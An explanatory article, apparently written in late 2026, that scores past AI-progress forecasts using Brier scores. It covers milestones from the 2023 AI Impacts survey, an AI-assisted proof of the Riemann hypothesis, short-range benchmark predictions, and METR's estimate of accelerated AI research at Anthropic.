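By December 2026, AI had done several things that respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey did not expect until the 2030s or later, including one they forecast for 2050. It had made much less progress on the survey's physical tasks. Most forecasts for only a year or two ahead have also been too cautious, except those from people who already expected very fast progress.

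### How to score a probability

Someone who gives an event a 20% chance is neither simply right nor simply wrong when it happens. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far off the forecast was. If *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

(*p* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to an event that happened scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, while one who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

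Scoring forecasts by their squared error rewards people for stating what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a squared error of 0.21 if they answer 70%, and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%.

One surprise is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Even if a person's 10% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about one in ten of the events will happen, and each of those forecasts will get a poor Brier score of 0.81. When an event happens after one forecaster gave it 10% and another gave it 20%, the odds that the second is the better forecaster only double, so it takes many questions to tell which is better.

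The questions also have to be fairly independent, and AI milestones are not. Suppose a survey gives ten milestones a 20% chance each. If they were independent, seven or more would happen less than one time in a thousand. But if all ten depend on the same improvement in general-purpose models, they have a 20% chance of all happening together, and ten misses are hardly more evidence than one. Recent progress did have such a common cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

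Timeline surveys are especially slow to score. Respondents in 2023 who gave probabilities for set years mostly gave them for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the earliest of those dates is 2033. The ten-year forecasts from 2016 can now be scored, but some of the scores don't help distinguish good forecasters from bad. The median respondent gave truck driving a 50% chance of being automatable within ten years, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it is now automatable. The forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 will score 0.01 if HLMI does not arrive by then, and a skeptic's 1% would score 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, and they are too close to show who understood AI better.

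### The 2023 milestones in December 2026

Until those deadlines pass, the best check is to see which milestones AI has already reached. The survey defines a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could get AI to do it in less than a year. One success is therefore enough to prove that a task is feasible, but a lack of successes is very little evidence that it isn't. A task may also have become feasible up to a year before anyone demonstrated it.

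| Milestone | Even chance, 2023 survey | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 or earlier | Met |
| Fine-tune a language model | 2028 or earlier | Met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | Mid-2030s or earlier | Met |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | Probably feasible |
| Run a new study and write the paper | 2042 | Partly met |
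| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2045 | Close |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Met, with some human guidance |
| Install the wiring in a house | After 2033 | Not met |

The payment site is the easiest to judge. By February 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer), each of which would take a person weeks or months. Both had flaws, but a website that takes payments is a far smaller job.

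For fine-tuning, the best evidence comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, including fine-tuning an older language model. A score of 1 means that the result matches a solution by human experts. Epoch AI reports that by the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on the five problems it attempted. Since then, the researcher Andrej Karpathy has built a system in which an AI agent changes the training code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change, and then repeats the process. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, describes the system as a sign that AI can improve models without a person at each step.

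The Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates, and its problems are hard for the best young mathematicians. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant.

Whether AI can replicate a paper is harder to judge. A system that runs its own experiments has most of the skills needed, but it must also make sense of results that don't match the original. A well-funded laboratory could probably get AI to do this within a year, which would be enough to meet the definition. On new research, Field notes that the Japanese company Sakana has released an "AI Scientist" whose papers have passed peer review at workshops. But workshops accept papers more readily than the conferences they accompany, and the survey's milestone was a paper good enough for a leading conference.

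The question about theorems requires AI to prove them routinely and to come up with them itself. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, which looks routine. But mathematicians had posed those problems, so it is still unclear whether AI has met the requirement to find worthwhile theorems.

Physical work lags well behind. No robot can install the wiring in a new house. Laundry is less clear, because robots do fold clothes in demonstrations, but the survey's standard is the quality and speed of a typical clothing-store employee. Respondents gave this task a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033, so their forecast may still prove right.

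The milestones also arrived in a different order than respondents expected. Respondents expected the new machine-learning study eight years before the solution to the famous mathematics problem, presumably because thousands of people publish such studies and hardly anyone solves such a problem. But ease of checking seems to have mattered more than how few people achieve something, and a computer can check a proof but not whether a study was worth doing.

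### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and announced the next day that every step was valid.

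The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a problem of this kind by 2050. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, and Todd gives the median answer as about 2054, so the date had not moved any closer after another year of progress. If the chance of success was the same every year, an even chance over 27 years implies about an 8% chance by November 2026, which gives a Brier score of 0.85. People who followed AI closely did little better. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters did, gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

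Claude worked with a human mathematician, Alpöge. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier setting and moving to another where two ideas could be combined, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, which also describes discovering the proof "working with Claude."

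This guidance matters if one reads the survey strictly. HLMI requires "unaided machines," and the questions about AI research exclude further human input. A reader who applies the same standard to the mathematics question could say that a person and a machine solved the problem together, so nobody has yet seen AI do it alone.

But respondents estimated when the task would be feasible, and the survey's definition of "feasible" has no condition about human help. Even on the strict reading, AI only has to be within a year of solving some long-standing problem by itself, and that problem could be much easier than the Riemann hypothesis. In September, AI had already helped OpenAI solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. After that and the hundreds of lesser problems, it would be hard to argue that no laboratory could manage this by late 2027. Because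 Alpöge took part in the work, the proof shouldn't be called a demonstration of unaided AI, but that is little reason to say the milestone is still decades away.

### Forecasts for a year or two ahead

Short-range forecasts allow a fairer test because their deadlines pass whether or not AI succeeds. The clearest miss is LEAP's forecast for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted a score of 33% in 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached it about five years early.

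Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%, which would mean solving eight of the 15 problems behind the 33% figure instead of five. The benchmark's problem set changes over time, which may explain the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that later scores could be lower but that its question will resolve at 33% or more. It adds that in an earlier study, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

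Forecasters did better in AI Digest's open survey for 2025, the one whose median date for HLMI was 2030. AI Digest is a project that explains AI progress to the public. The survey's 421 respondents forecast, around the start of 2025, where AI would stand by the end of the year. Most had found the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter, and 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI.

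| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
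| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The FrontierMath result is a little less impressive because about two-thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The revenue forecasts were far too low. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that their forecasts would still have been too low with the correct one.

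Four of the survey's other questions asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models in a particular area. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It stopped rating the fourth area, persuasion, so that forecast can't be scored. The Brier scores for the other three are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but they show that a group can predict benchmark scores very well without doing better than chance at predicting what those scores will lead to.

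In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Some forecasts were far off. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. Forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

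Todd gives two reasons for such errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so many people assumed a pace between the old trend and the new one. They also misread how benchmark scores rise. If each advance doubles a low score, going from 2% to 4% takes the same size of advance as going from 10% to 20%, and people who expect another two points will forecast much too low a score.

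The review covers questions selected by one participant, and Todd did not calculate Brier scores for the groups. The forecasts also covered a single burst of progress, so their errors are closer to one large error than to a dozen independent ones. If progress had slowed for 18 months, the superforecasters might have looked much more accurate than the company leaders.

The median LEAP expert's date of 2030 for 80% success on eight-hour software tasks already looks too late. Todd reports that AI reached that success rate for three-hour tasks in April 2026. Getting from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. According to Field, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every six months on average since 2019, and by some analyses every four months since 2024. At those rates, AI would reach eight hours between the fall of 2026 and early 2027. Measuring this progress is getting harder,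 however, because testers have few tasks that take a person several days.

### AI programming AI in 2026

AI has not reached the surveys' milestone of replacing AI researchers, since people still direct the research at every leading company, but it now does much of the work. Field writes that Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI, and that the company doubts they are eight times as productive. By August 2026, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision.

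Field also checked which of the warning signs that the 25 researchers named in their 2025 interviews had appeared. These were achievements that would suggest AI was close to improving itself repeatedly, with each version building a better one. Two were top performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students, and an AI system that trains and deploys a new model by itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have announced models that match the best human contestants. Field counts Sakana's papers and Karpathy's training agent as steps toward automated research, although neither has produced a leading model.

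These signs may mean that AI is about as close to improving itself as the researchers feared, or they may have been too easy to meet. A competition has problems with known answers, so a system could win it without being able to decide what to study. The measure the researchers most often proposed watching, the length of tasks AI can complete, is less open to this objection because it has no upper limit.

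The best evidence on how much all this speeds up progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the comparison was with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times that pace.

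That range is wide, and according to Lorica, the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

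Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already reached the level at which its safety policy calls for an early warning about automated research, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

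Few forecasters had expected a doubling so soon. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given an acceleration that large by November less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92, close to the worst possible.

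They responded by moving their dates, and all of them now expect an AI system that could replace a company's entire research staff in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the corresponding date was after 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also favors earlier dates but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. The estimated pace covers one company over about one year, and when growth is self-reinforcing, a small error in the pace can shift the result by years.

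### Whether to correct the long-range dates

Forecasters have tended to expect AI progress later than it came. LEAP's experts made this error on programming, superforecasters on revenue, conference authors on mathematics, and professional forecasters on AI's contribution to research. Their remaining forecasts are probably late too, and the obvious remedy is to move those dates earlier.

However, the HLMI forecast cannot simply be corrected by the same factor. Respondents expected the famous mathematics problem to take 27 years, and it took three, about a ninth as long. If HLMI had also taken a ninth of the 24 years they expected, it would have arrived in the middle of 2026.

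The long-range misses are also a biased sample. By 2026, the only 2050 forecasts we can score are those whose milestones arrived early, so every one of them was too late, however good the forecasters were. A fairer test also counts the milestones that haven't arrived. Respondents in 2023 thought six of the 39 tasks would take more than ten years. If each had a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, we would expect about 0.6 arrivals. AI has solved the famous mathematics problem and is close to at least one other milestone on that list. That is more than the forecasts implied, but these milestones are closely related, so they shouldn't count as separate surprises.

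Short-range forecasts do not have this problem, and their errors are less uniform. The AI Digest participants overestimated one benchmark score and public concern about technology. The boldest forecasts were too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. If truck driving is still not fully automatable, some of the 2016 survey's forecasts were also too early.

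Accurate short-term forecasts are also weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the long term. The AI Futures Project reports that AI Digest participants who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups disagreed about how far a high benchmark score is from being able to do every job, which a year of benchmark results could not settle.

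The most serious objection to a large correction is that the HLMI date depends on the hardest task, and the last tasks may be slow to automate. Early success at mathematics doesn't necessarily mean that AI will be able to wire a house any sooner. Field expects AI research to advance faster than other fields partly because developers can test automatically whether a program works. A robot has to try things in the real world, where each attempt takes time and can break something.

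An invented example shows how much this objection matters. Suppose a reader thinks two views are equally likely: a fast view, with an 80% chance of HLMI by 2047, and a slow view, with a 20% chance. The reader's overall estimate is 50%, as in the survey. Then AI solves a famous mathematics problem in 2026. If people who hold the fast view had given that a 30% chance and people who hold the slow view had given it 5%, the reader should become 86% confident in the fast view and raise the overall estimate to 71%. But people may hold the slow view because they think AI will be slow to master physical work, and they may have expected rapid progress in mathematics. If they had given the solution a 20% chance, the reader's estimate should rise only to 56%.

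The acceleration at Anthropic is a better reason to correct the HLMI date than any single milestone, because faster AI research could eventually speed up progress on the slow tasks too. About 20 years remain until 2047, so if progress toward HLMI is twice as fast as respondents assumed and stays that way, the date would move to about 2037. That is probably too early for physical work, since METR measured progress on well-defined tasks at a computer. If the pace kept rising, the date would be earlier than 2037.

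The evidence supports moving the forecast dates for programming, mathematics and much of AI research years earlier, and several of those milestones have already arrived early. The HLMI date should probably move earlier too, but by less. The date for full automation of labor should probably also move earlier, though nobody can yet estimate by how much. Robots that can wire a house, or fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant, would reduce that uncertainty more than another mathematical proof would.
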